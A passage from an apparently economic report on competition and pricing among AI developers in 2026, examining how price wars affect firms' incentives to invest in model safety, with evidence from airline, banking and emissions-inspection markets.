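DeepSeek grew without taking much money from Anthropic. Google lost far more, with its share of tokens falling from 38 percent in April to 11 percent in July, mainly because personal-assistant apps moved to DeepSeek. Open-weight developers won a noticeable share of spending only in July, after Z.ai released GLM 5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3. Customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for these models as for DeepSeek's, and used them for long tasks that had previously gone to closed models.

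A new model with a higher price can also fail to attract customers. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May at a higher price than its predecessor. By the end of the month, the new model handled only 7 percent of the Flash family's tokens, while the old one still handled 90 percent. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 30 percent of its family's tokens as soon as it launched in February and most of them by the next month.

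The payments company Ramp counts how many ordinary businesses, most of them American, pay each AI developer, whatever the amount. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) reports that 35.8 percent of them paid for OpenAI's products in October 2025 and 14.3 percent for Anthropic's. By April 2026, Anthropic led by 34.4 to 32.3 percent, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic overtook OpenAI while its tokens cost businesses almost twice as much, which is hard to explain if they choose mainly by price.

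Customers became more careful about cost over the summer. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Ramp data showing that the average price businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September. Between early August and September, the most capable models' share of usage fell from 53 to 45 percent. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, attributes the lower average price both to developers' price cuts and to customers moving to simpler models. He thinks Anthropic still has some power to charge more, but that this power is "wearing down" as OpenAI wins usage with lower prices.

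Anthropic's customers also spent less on its most expensive model, Fable 5, than on Opus 4.8, which cost half as much per token. Willison (2026) reproduces Ramp's breakdown of July spending on Anthropic models, in which Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 percent and Fable 5 for 8 percent.

The move to cheap open-weight models is much less visible among Ramp's customers. Only 3.6 percent of them pay for open-weight or Chinese models, while about one in eight of the large companies on Vercel's gateway were using an open-weight model in June. Teams that build software on a gateway can try new models more easily than most customers, so Vercel's figures may be a better guide to where the market is heading than to where it is now.

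### Switching and routing

Customers who buy through a gateway can replace one model with another by changing a single line of code. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, points out that API customers also usually have no subscription fee to lose by leaving. They still have to test the new model on their own tasks and perhaps rewrite some instructions. This takes little work for a chatbot that summarises emails, but much more for an agent that handles insurance claims.

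Routing software switches between models automatically. A small, cheap model classifies each request, and the router sends simple requests to an inexpensive model and difficult ones to a frontier model. If the chosen model is overloaded or fails, the router tries another, which happened for about 3.5 percent of requests on Vercel's gateway.

Routing work to cheaper models can save a customer a lot of money. Suppose a company sends all its work to a model that costs $10 per million tokens. If a router moves 80 percent of the tokens to a model that costs 50 cents per million, the company's average price falls to $2.40, although neither developer has cut its price. In July, the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6 percent entirely because customers chose different models. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least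 a tenth of their mix of models.

Frequent switching between models is mainly a habit of large software teams. Vercel's largest customers, those with over 10 million requests a month, regularly used 35 models on average. On Azure, by contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that slightly more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, down from over three-quarters in mid-2023. Most of the others still sent more than 90 percent of their usage to one model. The Azure records end in June 2025 and cover a narrower range of models, so the typical company may have become more flexible since then. Vercel sells the routing service its customers use, so it has an interest in presenting such services as widely needed.

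Subscriptions and contracts make customers slower to switch developers. A subscriber who has paid a flat fee gains nothing from a rival's lower token price until the subscription ends, and may already be getting tokens far below list price. A large company that changes supplier may have to repeat its security and legal checks and retrain its staff. It may also have to give up an agent tool built around the old supplier's models. Companies sometimes leave anyway. Roytburg mentions that Microsoft cancelled its subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

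Some businesses avoid the choice by paying two developers. Kharazian (2026) found in February that 16 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year earlier. These businesses may want different models for different teams, or be trying out a second supplier before dropping one. Rivalry would be more intense in the second case, because each developer would be competing for a customer's whole budget.

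### Capability, price and being first

The best evidence that customers choose by capability is Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway. In July, it received 65 percent of spending, even though its tokens cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from all other developers and customers could leave by changing one line of code. Capability here has to include more than benchmark scores, since Claude did not always lead on them. In Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025), Kharazian also linked the growth in business use during 2025 to a large improvement in models, and the later stall to the effect of that improvement wearing off. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models was shrinking and that competition was moving toward cost, reliability and practical usefulness.

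DeepSeek's growth, the slow start of Gemini 3.5 Flash and the July change in model choice support the view that customers choose by price, but most of this movement involved tokens that bring in little money. In coding on Vercel's gateway in May, DeepSeek accounted for 49 percent of tokens and 4 percent of spending, while Anthropic accounted for 28 percent of tokens and 70 percent of spending. An Anthropic token therefore cost about 30 times as much as a DeepSeek one, and customers bought large amounts of both.

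Some evidence supports the view that customers choose the product that came first. Okta, which manages logins for businesses, credits the early lead of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant released in June 2022, to its being first. OpenAI also kept a large business after launching ChatGPT. In a survey of large companies by the venture capital firm a16z, OpenAI received about 56 percent of their AI spending, well above its share on Vercel's gateway. Contracts and habit may explain part of that difference, though the two groups of customers are hardly comparable.

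Early leads have nonetheless eroded. On Langfuse, a service that software teams use to monitor their AI applications, OpenAI's share fell from 82.7 percent in October 2024 to 55.3 percent in September 2025 (Langfuse, 2025). In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) calculated that a standard index of market concentration, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. That is equivalent to a change from about two equal competitors to about five.

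Customers mostly choose by capability in some parts of the market and by price in others. In April, Anthropic received 87 percent of spending on back-office agents, which do work such as processing documents, but handled only 7 percent of tokens in consumer apps. Vercel says this is because customers pay more where mistakes are expensive. Its April figures do not fit this explanation well, because back-office agents accounted for 15 percent of tokens but only 6 percent of spending. The June figures fit much better, at 5 percent of tokens and 14 percent of spending.

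A single customer often chooses by capability for some tasks and by price for others. One application, for example, can send its planning to Claude and its summaries to DeepSeek. As cheaper models improve, customers can choose by price for more tasks. Kharazian told Roytburg that companies were making mid-range models such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet the default for their staff because these had become very good as well as cheap. A frontier developer can therefore lose work to price competition even when no rival has a better model.

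The effect of release dates is much harder to isolate. A new model is usually better than the last one, arrives with publicity and may have a different price or a free trial. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was free but limited in use when Fradkin studied it. Comparing usage before and after a launch isolates the model's effect only if nothing else changed at the same time and the launch did not itself bring new customers to the platform. Even then, the comparison does not show whether customers chose the model because it was new or because it was better. Gemini 3.5 Flash suggests that being new is not enough to overcome a higher price, but it is a single case.

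The ideal experiment would give randomly chosen customers access to a new model and make others wait. If OpenAI published Luna's usage before and after its 80 percent price cut, the data would at least isolate the response to price, since the model itself did not change. Neither the OpenRouter studies nor the gateway figures measure how much a developer loses by launching a month after a rival, which is the number that would matter most for judging how much pressure there is to shorten safety testing.

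### Whether buyers pay for safety

The demand studies do not measure safety. Demirer and colleagues account for price, speed, benchmark scores and the amount of text a model accepts, but they cannot separate any extra that buyers pay for a safer model from what they pay for other unmeasured qualities. Part of the premium for closed models could reflect trust. Demirer and colleagues suggest that buyers may avoid open-weight models because of privacy concerns, weaker brands and less customer support. These are mostly risks to the buyer, and a company that pays to protect its own data may still pay nothing to prevent harm to other people.

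The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 gives a rough idea of how customers respond to a safety problem. In its first four days, the model received 22 requests on Vercel's gateway for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Export controls imposed over a flaw in its safeguards then took it offline. When it came back on July 1, daily usage returned almost exactly to its earlier level, and the model accounted for 13.2 percent of all spending on the gateway that month.

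Publicity about the flaw evidently did not destroy demand. But nine in ten of the teams that used Fable 5 in July had not used it before the suspension. Some early users may have moved to other models and stayed there, or many more teams may have tried it in July because they had a month rather than four days. Vercel did not report how many of the original teams came back. A low number could reflect either the flaw or the suspension, which cut off every customer, including those who would have kept using the model despite the flaw.

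## How price cuts change the incentive to pay for safety

A developer that cared only about profit would pay for a safety measure whenever the total margin on the sales it protected exceeded its cost. A price cut reduces the margin on each sale but usually brings in more sales, so it can make the same measure less or more worthwhile. Real developers have other motives too, and this rule describes only the effect of the profit motive.

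### The margin rule

Suppose a developer sells 1 billion units a year at $10 each, where a unit is a million tokens. Each unit costs $6.50 to serve, leaving a margin of $3.50, or $3.5 billion a year in total. A testing programme would cost $100 million a year. Without it, the developer expects to lose 4 percent of its sales, for example because there is a one-in-five chance of an incident that would drive away a fifth of its customers. The programme therefore protects 4 percent of $3.5 billion, or $140 million a year, and is worth buying.

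The table shows what the programme is worth if the developer then cuts its price to $8. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Price | Unit cost | Units sold | Total margin | Value of protecting 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $10 | $6.50 | 1.0bn | $3.50bn | $140m |
| 40 percent more sales | $8 | $6.50 | 1.4bn | $2.10bn | $84m |
| 150 percent more sales | $8 | $6.50 | 2.5bn | $3.75bn | $150m |
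| 40 percent more sales and cheaper serving | $8 | $4.50 | 1.4bn | $4.90bn | $196m |

If serving costs stay the same, sales must grow by at least 67 percent for the programme to remain worthwhile. If the cost per unit falls by as much as the price, the margin stays at $3.50 and the new customers make the programme more valuable.

If serving costs don't change, the value of the programme rises and falls with the total margin. A developer that cuts its price because it expects to earn more overall therefore has more reason to protect its sales. One that has to match a rival's cut usually has a smaller total margin and less reason to pay for safety, but matching may still be better than keeping the old price. If this developer had kept its price at $10 and lost half its customers, the programme would have been worth only $70 million.

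How much sales grow depends on the price elasticity of demand. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of −1.11 from data on hosts of the same open-weight model. At that elasticity, a 20 percent price cut raises sales by about 28 percent, and the programme would be worth about $77 million. For the same cut to raise sales by 150 percent, the elasticity would have to be about −4. If every developer cut its price at once, sales would grow less than the −1.11 estimate implies.

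A developer with a higher margin needs less extra volume to make up for a price cut. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. If it cut all its prices by 20 percent and its costs did not change, it would keep 65 cents instead, and its sales volume would have to grow by 31 percent to compensate. At an elasticity of −1.11, volume would grow by almost that much. The same price cut that removes two-fifths of the programme's value in the table would therefore leave Anthropic's incentive nearly unchanged.

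Higher sales do not make it easier to pay for safeguards that run on every query, because the total cost of these safeguards grows with sales. Suppose a misuse classifier adds 1 percent to a serving cost of $6.50 per unit, or 6.5 cents, and prevents the loss of 4 percent of sales. At a price of $10, the classifier protects 14 cents of margin per unit, so it is worth running. At $8, it protects only 6 cents, so the developer loses money on it however many customers it gains. A cheaper classifier or a larger margin would change that, so research like Anthropic's on low-cost classifiers is especially valuable in a price war.

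A price cut may also change the share of sales that a developer would lose after a failure. Cheap tokens attract simple work in bulk, and customers who buy them for summaries may not leave over a failure that would alarm a bank. But more usage also creates more chances for failures.

### Reputation and the temptation to skimp

Customers who cannot inspect a product have to trust the seller, who could save money by quietly lowering its quality. Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that the prospect of repeat business keeps such a seller honest only if the price is high enough above the costs the seller could avoid or recover by leaving the market. At that price, the seller can expect profits on future sales if it stays honest, and it will do so if losing those profits would cost it more than it could gain by cheating.

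Giving a firm a reason to maintain quality generally requires a price above the one perfect competition would produce. Klein and Leffler also used this argument to explain why firms invest in assets that are useful only to them, and why heavy advertising can be a sign of reliability. A firm that has spent heavily on its brand loses that investment if customers stop trusting it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's data centres give it less reason to stay reliable than its brand does, because it could rent the computers to someone else.

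Competition from new sellers need not eliminate high margins, as the economist Carl Shapiro explained in 1983. A newcomer without a reputation loses money at first, because it has to sell good products cheaply until buyers learn that they are good. The premium it charges later recovers these early losses.

A simple calculation shows how large the margin has to be. Suppose a firm earns a margin *m* on each unit and sells one unit a year forever. By skimping on safety it can save *s* per unit. Buyers discover this at a rate *p* per year and then never buy from it again. The firm discounts future income at a rate *r* per year. Honest sales are worth *m/r* today. Skimping brings in *m + s* a year, but only until buyers find out, so it is worth *(m + s)/(r + p)*. Honesty pays if

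*m/r ≥ (m + s)/(r + p)*

which simplifies to

*m ≥ rs/p*

Suppose skimping on safety saves a firm 50 cents per unit and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. If buyers discover the skimping at a rate of 50 percent a year, or after two years on average, a profit margin of 10 cents per unit is enough to deter it. If they discover it at a rate of 2 percent a year, or after 50 years on average, the margin has to be $2.50.

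The developer in the earlier example earned $3.50 per unit, which gave it enough reason to avoid both faults that buyers would notice within a few years and faults that might take 50 years to appear. If it cuts its price to $8 and its costs stay the same, it earns $1.50, which is still enough for the first kind of fault but not the second. A price cut therefore weakens protection against rare failures well before it weakens protection against common ones.

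The required margin is larger if buyers are forgiving. If the firm loses only a fifth of its sales after discovery, the margin has to be five times as large, which comes to 50 cents in the first case and $12.50 in the second. Fable 5's usage recovered after its suspension, which suggests that customers may forgive at least some safety problems.

The incentive to pay for safety depends on the margin the firm expects in future, so a brief promotion does little to weaken it. A firm that may lose its market anyway has less to protect. If it expects a 20 percent chance each year of being overtaken for reasons unrelated to safety, it in effect discounts the future at 30 percent instead of 10, and the margins required to justify safety spending triple. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a review by a researcher at an AI insurance company, reports theoretical work in which reputation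 does less to improve safety when there are more firms or when their products are more alike.

Reputation gives firms no incentive to prevent a disaster that would end every firm. It normally encourages firms to spend on safety because customers leave careless firms for careful ones. After such a disaster, no careful firm would be left to gain those customers, and until then buyers might see no difference between careful and careless firms.

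Suppose the developer could save $500 million a year by skimping on safety, but this would raise the yearly risk of disaster from 1 percent, all of it from rivals, to 1.1 percent. The developer's future margins, at $3.5 billion a year, are worth about $32 billion today, so the added risk costs it about $32 million a year, far less than it saves. If the disaster would also cost everyone else $1 trillion, the added risk would cost them about $1 billion a year, twice the developer's saving. After the price cut to $8 with 40 percent more sales, the developer's own expected loss falls to about $19 million a year. The price cut slightly strengthens the incentive to skimp, but reversing it would not remove that incentive. This calculation leaves out the personal reasons the company's leaders would have to avoid a catastrophe.

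### Model providers and their business customers

Many AI models reach the public through other companies, which have their own reasons to want the models to be safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use an AI chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can train the model further on its own data or pay the provider to make the model safer.

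Tsoy models one provider and several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each firm separately, and each firm decides whether to add more safety training. Finally, the firms choose how much to produce, and the market sets their prices. Accidents cost the firms money in proportion to their use of the provider's model, while the provider pays none of these costs directly.

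Each firm wants its model to have a total amount of safety training *K*, measured in useful data points:

*K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))*

Here *λ* is the cost of a data point, *b* is the part of the accident cost per unit of output that training can reduce, and *β* measures how quickly accidents become rarer as training grows. *A* is the profit a firm loses when its cost per unit rises by one. The firm adds enough training to reach *K*, or none if the provider has already done that much. If *β* is 1, the firm wants twice as much training only when accidents become four times as costly.

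Competition affects *A* in two ways. With more competitors, each firm sells less and has less profit to protect, so it wants less safety training. But a firm with fewer accidents also has lower costs than its rivals and can take customers from them. This gain is largely its rivals' loss, so competing firms invest more in safety than they would to maximise their combined profits.

Both effects appear when the number of firms rises from two to five. If their products are fairly close substitutes, at 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, and *β* is 1, each firm wants about 20 percent less safety training, which makes its model less safe. The level that would maximise the firms' combined profits falls much further, so the amount by which each firm's safety training exceeds it grows from about 29 percent to about 91 percent.

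The industry's preferred level of safety spending is a low standard for the public, because it reflects only profits. Tsoy also compares the firms' choices with the level that would be best if consumers' gains from buying the products counted too. Firms can exceed that level as well if competition is intense enough, but it still leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents.

The provider invests in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model. However, it has already paid for the training by the time it negotiates, and each firm agrees to hand over only part of what it gains. The firms might be willing to pay for more training if they acted together, but they negotiate separately. The provider may therefore invest less than would be best even for the industry itself. But the same training benefits every customer, so with enough customers the provider may invest so much in safety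 that the firms invest nothing themselves.

The form of the fee also affects how much the provider invests in safety. A token fee makes each sale more expensive for the firm, which then sells less and loses market share to its rivals. With five firms and the same assumptions as before, every dollar the provider collects in token fees costs a firm about $1.41 in profit. A flat fee, which Tsoy calls a subscription, is charged on top of tokens sold at cost and reduces the firm's profit by one dollar for every dollar collected. If the provider and the firm have equal bargaining power, the provider receives about 50 percent of the value of a safety improvement under flat fees and 35 percent under token fees. It therefore invests more under flat fees.

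By this reasoning, the industry's shift from flat subscriptions to usage-based pricing reduces developers' incentive to invest in safety. The effect on the finished product may be smaller, because as long as the firms add their own training, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out and the total stays at *K*. Flat fees make the product safer only if they lead the provider to do more training than the firms would have wanted on their own.

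Tsoy's main model has a single provider, so it does not describe a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Tsoy sketches the case of rival providers in an appendix. If firms find it somewhat difficult to switch providers, competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment the same. A firm can use a rival's offer to negotiate a lower fee, but an improvement in safety still adds as much to that fee as before. If switching were effortless, competition would eliminate the providers' earnings and they would leave the market.

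This seems to contradict the margin rule, under which a lower price makes safety less worthwhile, but the two differ in how safety earns money. In Tsoy's model, customers pay extra for a safer AI model, and a price war does not change that extra amount. Under the margin rule, safety keeps customers from leaving, and each customer is worth less after a price cut. The margin rule better fits a developer whose safety work mainly prevents scandals. Demand studies so far have not isolated any premium that customers pay for safety, so there is little evidence that Tsoy's model fits AI developers.

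Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. The formula applies to fairly minor errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more training data. It assumes that no firm gains enough of an advantage from AI to drive the others out of business. These assumptions may be reasonable for the travel agencies, but the formula is little help in judging whether a developer would spend enough to keep its model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

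### When computing power gets cheaper

In the most favourable case in the table, serving became cheaper, which let the developer cut its price, and spending on safety became more worthwhile. But cheaper computing power also makes it easier to build more capable models, which may be harder to make safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this trade-off.

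In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a fixed prize. More safety work reduces the chance of a disaster, in which nobody receives the prize and every developer suffers a loss. Performance *P* and safety *S* depend on computing power as follows:

*P = B·X_P^β*

*S = A·X_S^α·P^(−θ)*

*X_P* and *X_S* are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety. *S* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents *α* and *β*, which are separate from Tsoy's, measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a model safe as it becomes more capable.

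If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so that safety and performance each grow with the square root of computing power. If *θ* is 0.5, the doubling improves odds of 9 to 1 to about 10.7 to 1. If *θ* is 1.5, it worsens them to about 7.6 to 1, despite the extra computing power for safety.

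Jensen and colleagues found that, when the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

*θ > α/β*

In the example the threshold is 1. Above it, higher prices for computing power improve safety overall, because holding back performance helps safety more than the lost safety work hurts it. Below it, cheaper computing power makes everyone safer. The model could not be solved exactly, so this result is a regular pattern found by computer across many combinations of values, not a mathematical proof. Nobody has measured *θ* for current AI systems.

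The model does not include token prices, but it can be extended to them. A lasting price war would make the prize less valuable. If it also reduced the developers' loss from a disaster in the same proportion, it would affect their choices in the same way as more expensive computing power. Halving both the prize and the loss would be like doubling the price of computing power. Lower token prices would then improve safety if *θ* were above the threshold and worsen it otherwise. If the loss from a disaster stayed the same while the prize shrank, developers would have another reason to be careful.

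Developers do not all pay the same for computing power, and OpenAI believed it had secured its supply cheaply. In the model, a large enough cost advantage leads to a very safe outcome, because the other developers can hardly compete and the favoured one can afford to spend heavily on safety. A moderate advantage may make the outcome less safe, because the favoured developer improves its performance while the others are still close enough to compete. The result depends on the prize staying the same size however good the winner's model is. Developers that also value capability for its own sake would have less reason to ease off on improving performance once they were ahead.

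### Ordinary and extreme accidents

A developer can expect to earn money by preventing the accidents its customers notice. Trout gives the example of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations make businesses reluctant to use AI for important work, so a developer that solved the problem would win customers. Much safety work of this kind also improves the product, and fierce competition may lead developers to do more of it.

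Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage. Customers are unlikely to see any difference in the months when they are choosing between two models, and many possible victims are not customers. A startup that has to show investors rapid growth may also be unable to wait for the benefits. Trout therefore expects competing developers to pay to prevent frequent product accidents but neglect extreme ones.

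Trout supports this with a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers said that safety research should have a higher priority. When the examples of safety research in the question included work on biased AI decisions, about as many respondents wanted a higher priority, but fewer wanted a much higher one. Trout infers that researchers consider catastrophic risks especially neglected. The survey is weak evidence about competition because it measured opinions about priorities, not what companies spent or why.

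Fundamental safety research costs the same however many customers a developer has, so a developer that loses sales to new competitors has less to gain from it. Rivals can also copy a published method without paying for the research, so a discovery may make the whole industry safer without protecting any sales of the developer that paid for it.

Thin margins can also reduce safety spending when a company is struggling to survive. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can go bankrupt either because it earns too little or because it has to pay for an accident. The firm may take more care than society needs if accident costs are the greater threat, but it takes too little if low profits are, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. A price war makes low profits more likely to be the greater threat, although a developer with patient investors can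 keep paying for safety while it loses money.

A severe accident could also damage developers that had nothing to do with it. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, public opposition and stricter regulation hurt the whole American nuclear industry. Each operator depended on the others' care, but none could earn back the full value of its own precautions. The operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety practices. Their mutual insurer now requires membership and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout warns that one careless AI developer could similarly turn the public against all developers.

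AI developers have nonetheless paid for some protection against extreme misuse, such as Fable 5's biology and cyber safeguards. Concern about the harm itself may explain this, but regulation can also give a developer a commercial reason, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Two weeks of lost sales is about 4 percent of a model's yearly revenue. That share was enough to justify the testing programme at a price of $10, but not at $8, with 40 percent more sales and no saving in costs.

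## Competition and safety in airlines, banks and inspection markets

If thin margins weaken the incentive to pay for safety, an airline should have more accidents after a financially bad year than after a good one. Economists have tested this and similar predictions in industries with much longer records than AI. Competition improved service in supermarkets and had no visible effect on the overall accident rate of American airlines, but it led vehicle inspectors to pass cars that should have failed.

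### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether an airline's operating margin in one year predicted its accidents in the next. The lag matters because a crash itself reduces profits. Accidents included any event that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged the aircraft. Rose controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, Alaska's harsh conditions and anything that affected all airlines in a given year.

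An airline with an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42, or one fewer per four million. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 15 percent.

Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average to check whether good managers were just better at both making money and preventing accidents. This comparison showed a larger and more precise effect. The same airline tended to have more accidents after its less profitable years, which is hard to explain by lasting differences in management.

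The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample and did not clearly appear among the six largest. Rose found the same pattern in reports of incidents, which are dangerous events that don't result in an accident. Small airlines reported 4 to 8 percent fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of margin. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reports, though an airline that takes safety seriously may also report more of its incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may differ because they can raise money more easily in a bad year and because regulators may watch them more closely.

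Devra Golbe had found no such link in 1986. Among 11 large domestic airlines in 1963–66 and 1967–70, the more profitable ones had slightly more accidents, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Accidents are so rare that even a substantial effect might not show up in a sample of this size. Golbe also looked only at the biggest airlines, where Rose later found no clear effect either, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

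A later study by Peter Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated pattern. BYU, Madsen's university, said airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7 percent less likely. One explanation is that managers close to a target are the most tempted to save a little on safety to reach it. If so, a company that has just become profitable could be under more pressure to cut corners on safety than one with large losses and patient investors.

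### Accident rates after deregulation

The US government stopped controlling air fares and routes in 1978, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety. Many people feared that price competition would force airlines to spend less on maintenance and training. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reviewed the research on airline safety after deregulation.

After deregulation, accident rates kept falling at about the same pace as before. Among established airlines, accidents per million departures fell by 54 percent between 1970–78 and 1979–85, and accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent. A study of 42 jet engines at seven airlines found that the engines went longer between shop visits after deregulation but were no more likely to shut down in flight. The airlines seem to have cut engine maintenance costs without making the engines less reliable.

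These figures cannot rule out a modest harmful effect from deregulation, because aircraft and air traffic control were improving throughout the period. Rose's estimates imply that a fall of 5 percentage points in an airline's margin raises its accident rate by about 5 percent. If deregulation had cut every airline's margin by that much, accidents would have fallen by 54 percent instead of 56 percent, a difference too small to see in the totals.

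New airlines had a worse record on fatal accidents. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines. But only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths on domestic flights, with one fatal accident each, so the comparison depends on very few events. Most studies that counted all accidents found the new airlines no worse than the established ones. One found that their accident rate was less than half that of established airlines and suggested that regulators had watched the new airlines more closely.

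Small commuter airlines provide better evidence of how regulation affects safety. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules for these airlines on pilot qualifications, crew training and maintenance, and for the first time specified minimum equipment for some flights. Their passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the improvement came from fewer accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules addressed.

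Cheaper fares also improved safety by drawing travellers away from the roads. One study estimated that deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose thought this implausibly high, but even a fifth of that would be more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers killed on American airlines in any of the previous ten years. A cheaper AI model could likewise reduce harm if it kept customers from using a riskier one, such as an open-weight model on a host that does not filter for misuse.

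### What a crash costs an airline

Airlines insure against most of the direct costs of an accident, but not against the loss of customers. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) measured how much business airlines lost and how far their share prices fell after fatal accidents between 1960 and 1985.

After an accident with passengers on board, the airline's market value fell by an average of 1.3 percent on the first trading day, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars, which is small compared with the harm to everyone affected. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that airlines lost almost no customers after accidents that happened before deregulation. In 13 accidents after deregulation, airlines seem to have lost traffic equal to 10 to 15 percent of one month's business, mostly within two months. That estimate is barely distinguishable from zero.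 It also implies more than $100 million in lost revenue per accident, which is hard to reconcile with the much smaller fall in market value.

Investors reacted more strongly when the regulator intervened. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979, killing 273 people, its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10 percent of its market value in four days. Its shares fell another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, the FAA did not ground the fleet and the share price barely moved. About a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it in the first two weeks after that crash, but bookings were nearly back to normal within eight weeks.

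AI customers behaved similarly after the suspension of Fable 5, when usage recovered almost immediately. In both cases the regulator seems to have done more commercial damage than customers did.

As Rose points out, a weak reaction to a crash does not prove that reputation is useless. Passengers know that flying carries some risk, and one accident may tell them little about whether an airline is careless. They might still stop flying with an airline if they knew it had cut maintenance. Or they might not know which airlines are safer. Researchers cannot tell these possibilities apart by studying what happens after crashes.

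### Bank profits and risk-taking

Deposit insurance gives banks a special reason to take risks, because most of their customers lose nothing if the bank fails. Michael Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that limits on competition had discouraged this risk-taking, because a protected bank expects years of good profits and loses them if it fails.

Suppose a bank's future profits are worth $50 million today. It can take a gamble that has a 50 percent chance of earning $30 million and otherwise ruins the bank. The expected gain is $15 million and the expected loss is $25 million, so the bank refuses. If new competitors reduce the value of its future profits to $20 million, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the gamble becomes worth taking. This is the same argument as the one for reputation, except that the bank loses its future profits by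 failing rather than by being found out.

Keeley tested this on large American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, when states were loosening their restrictions on competition. Banks whose market value was high relative to the book value of their assets, which Keeley took as a sign of market power, held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which implies that depositors with money at risk considered them safer. The main weakness of the test is that a high market value can also reflect good management, and a well-managed bank would probably be safer however many rivals it had.

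John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, predicted the opposite by looking at the bank's borrowers. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans, which encourages borrowers to take risks. For example, a firm borrows $100 and can choose between a project that returns $120 for certain and one that has a 50 percent chance of returning $130 and otherwise returns nothing. If the interest rate is 5 percent, the firm keeps $15 from the safe project and on average $12.50 from the risky one, because it does not repay the loan if the project fails. At 12 percent, it keeps $8 from the safe project and on average $9 from the risky one. Competition lowers the interest rate, so the firm chooses the safe project and the bank becomes safer too.

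Both arguments are logically sound, so the question is which effect is larger. Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin (2017) studied this in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, using the fact that American states opened their borders to one another's banks at different times in the 1980s and 1990s. Banks faced a greater threat from newly admitted rivals nearby than from distant ones, so the reform put more pressure on some banks than on others in the same state. Because the pressure varied with both timing and distance, differences in management are much less likely to explain the result than in Keeley's study.

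Banks that faced more competition became riskier. Their profits and the value of their future business fell, they did less lending based on long relationships with borrowers, and they moved further into services outside traditional banking. For this reform at least, Keeley's effect outweighed Boyd and De Nicoló's. The result may not apply to industries without deposit insurance, where customers have more reason to watch what a firm does with their money.

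### Customers who want a lax standard

Airline passengers and bank depositors want a safe company, even if they cannot identify one, but owners of polluting cars want a careless emissions inspector. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010.

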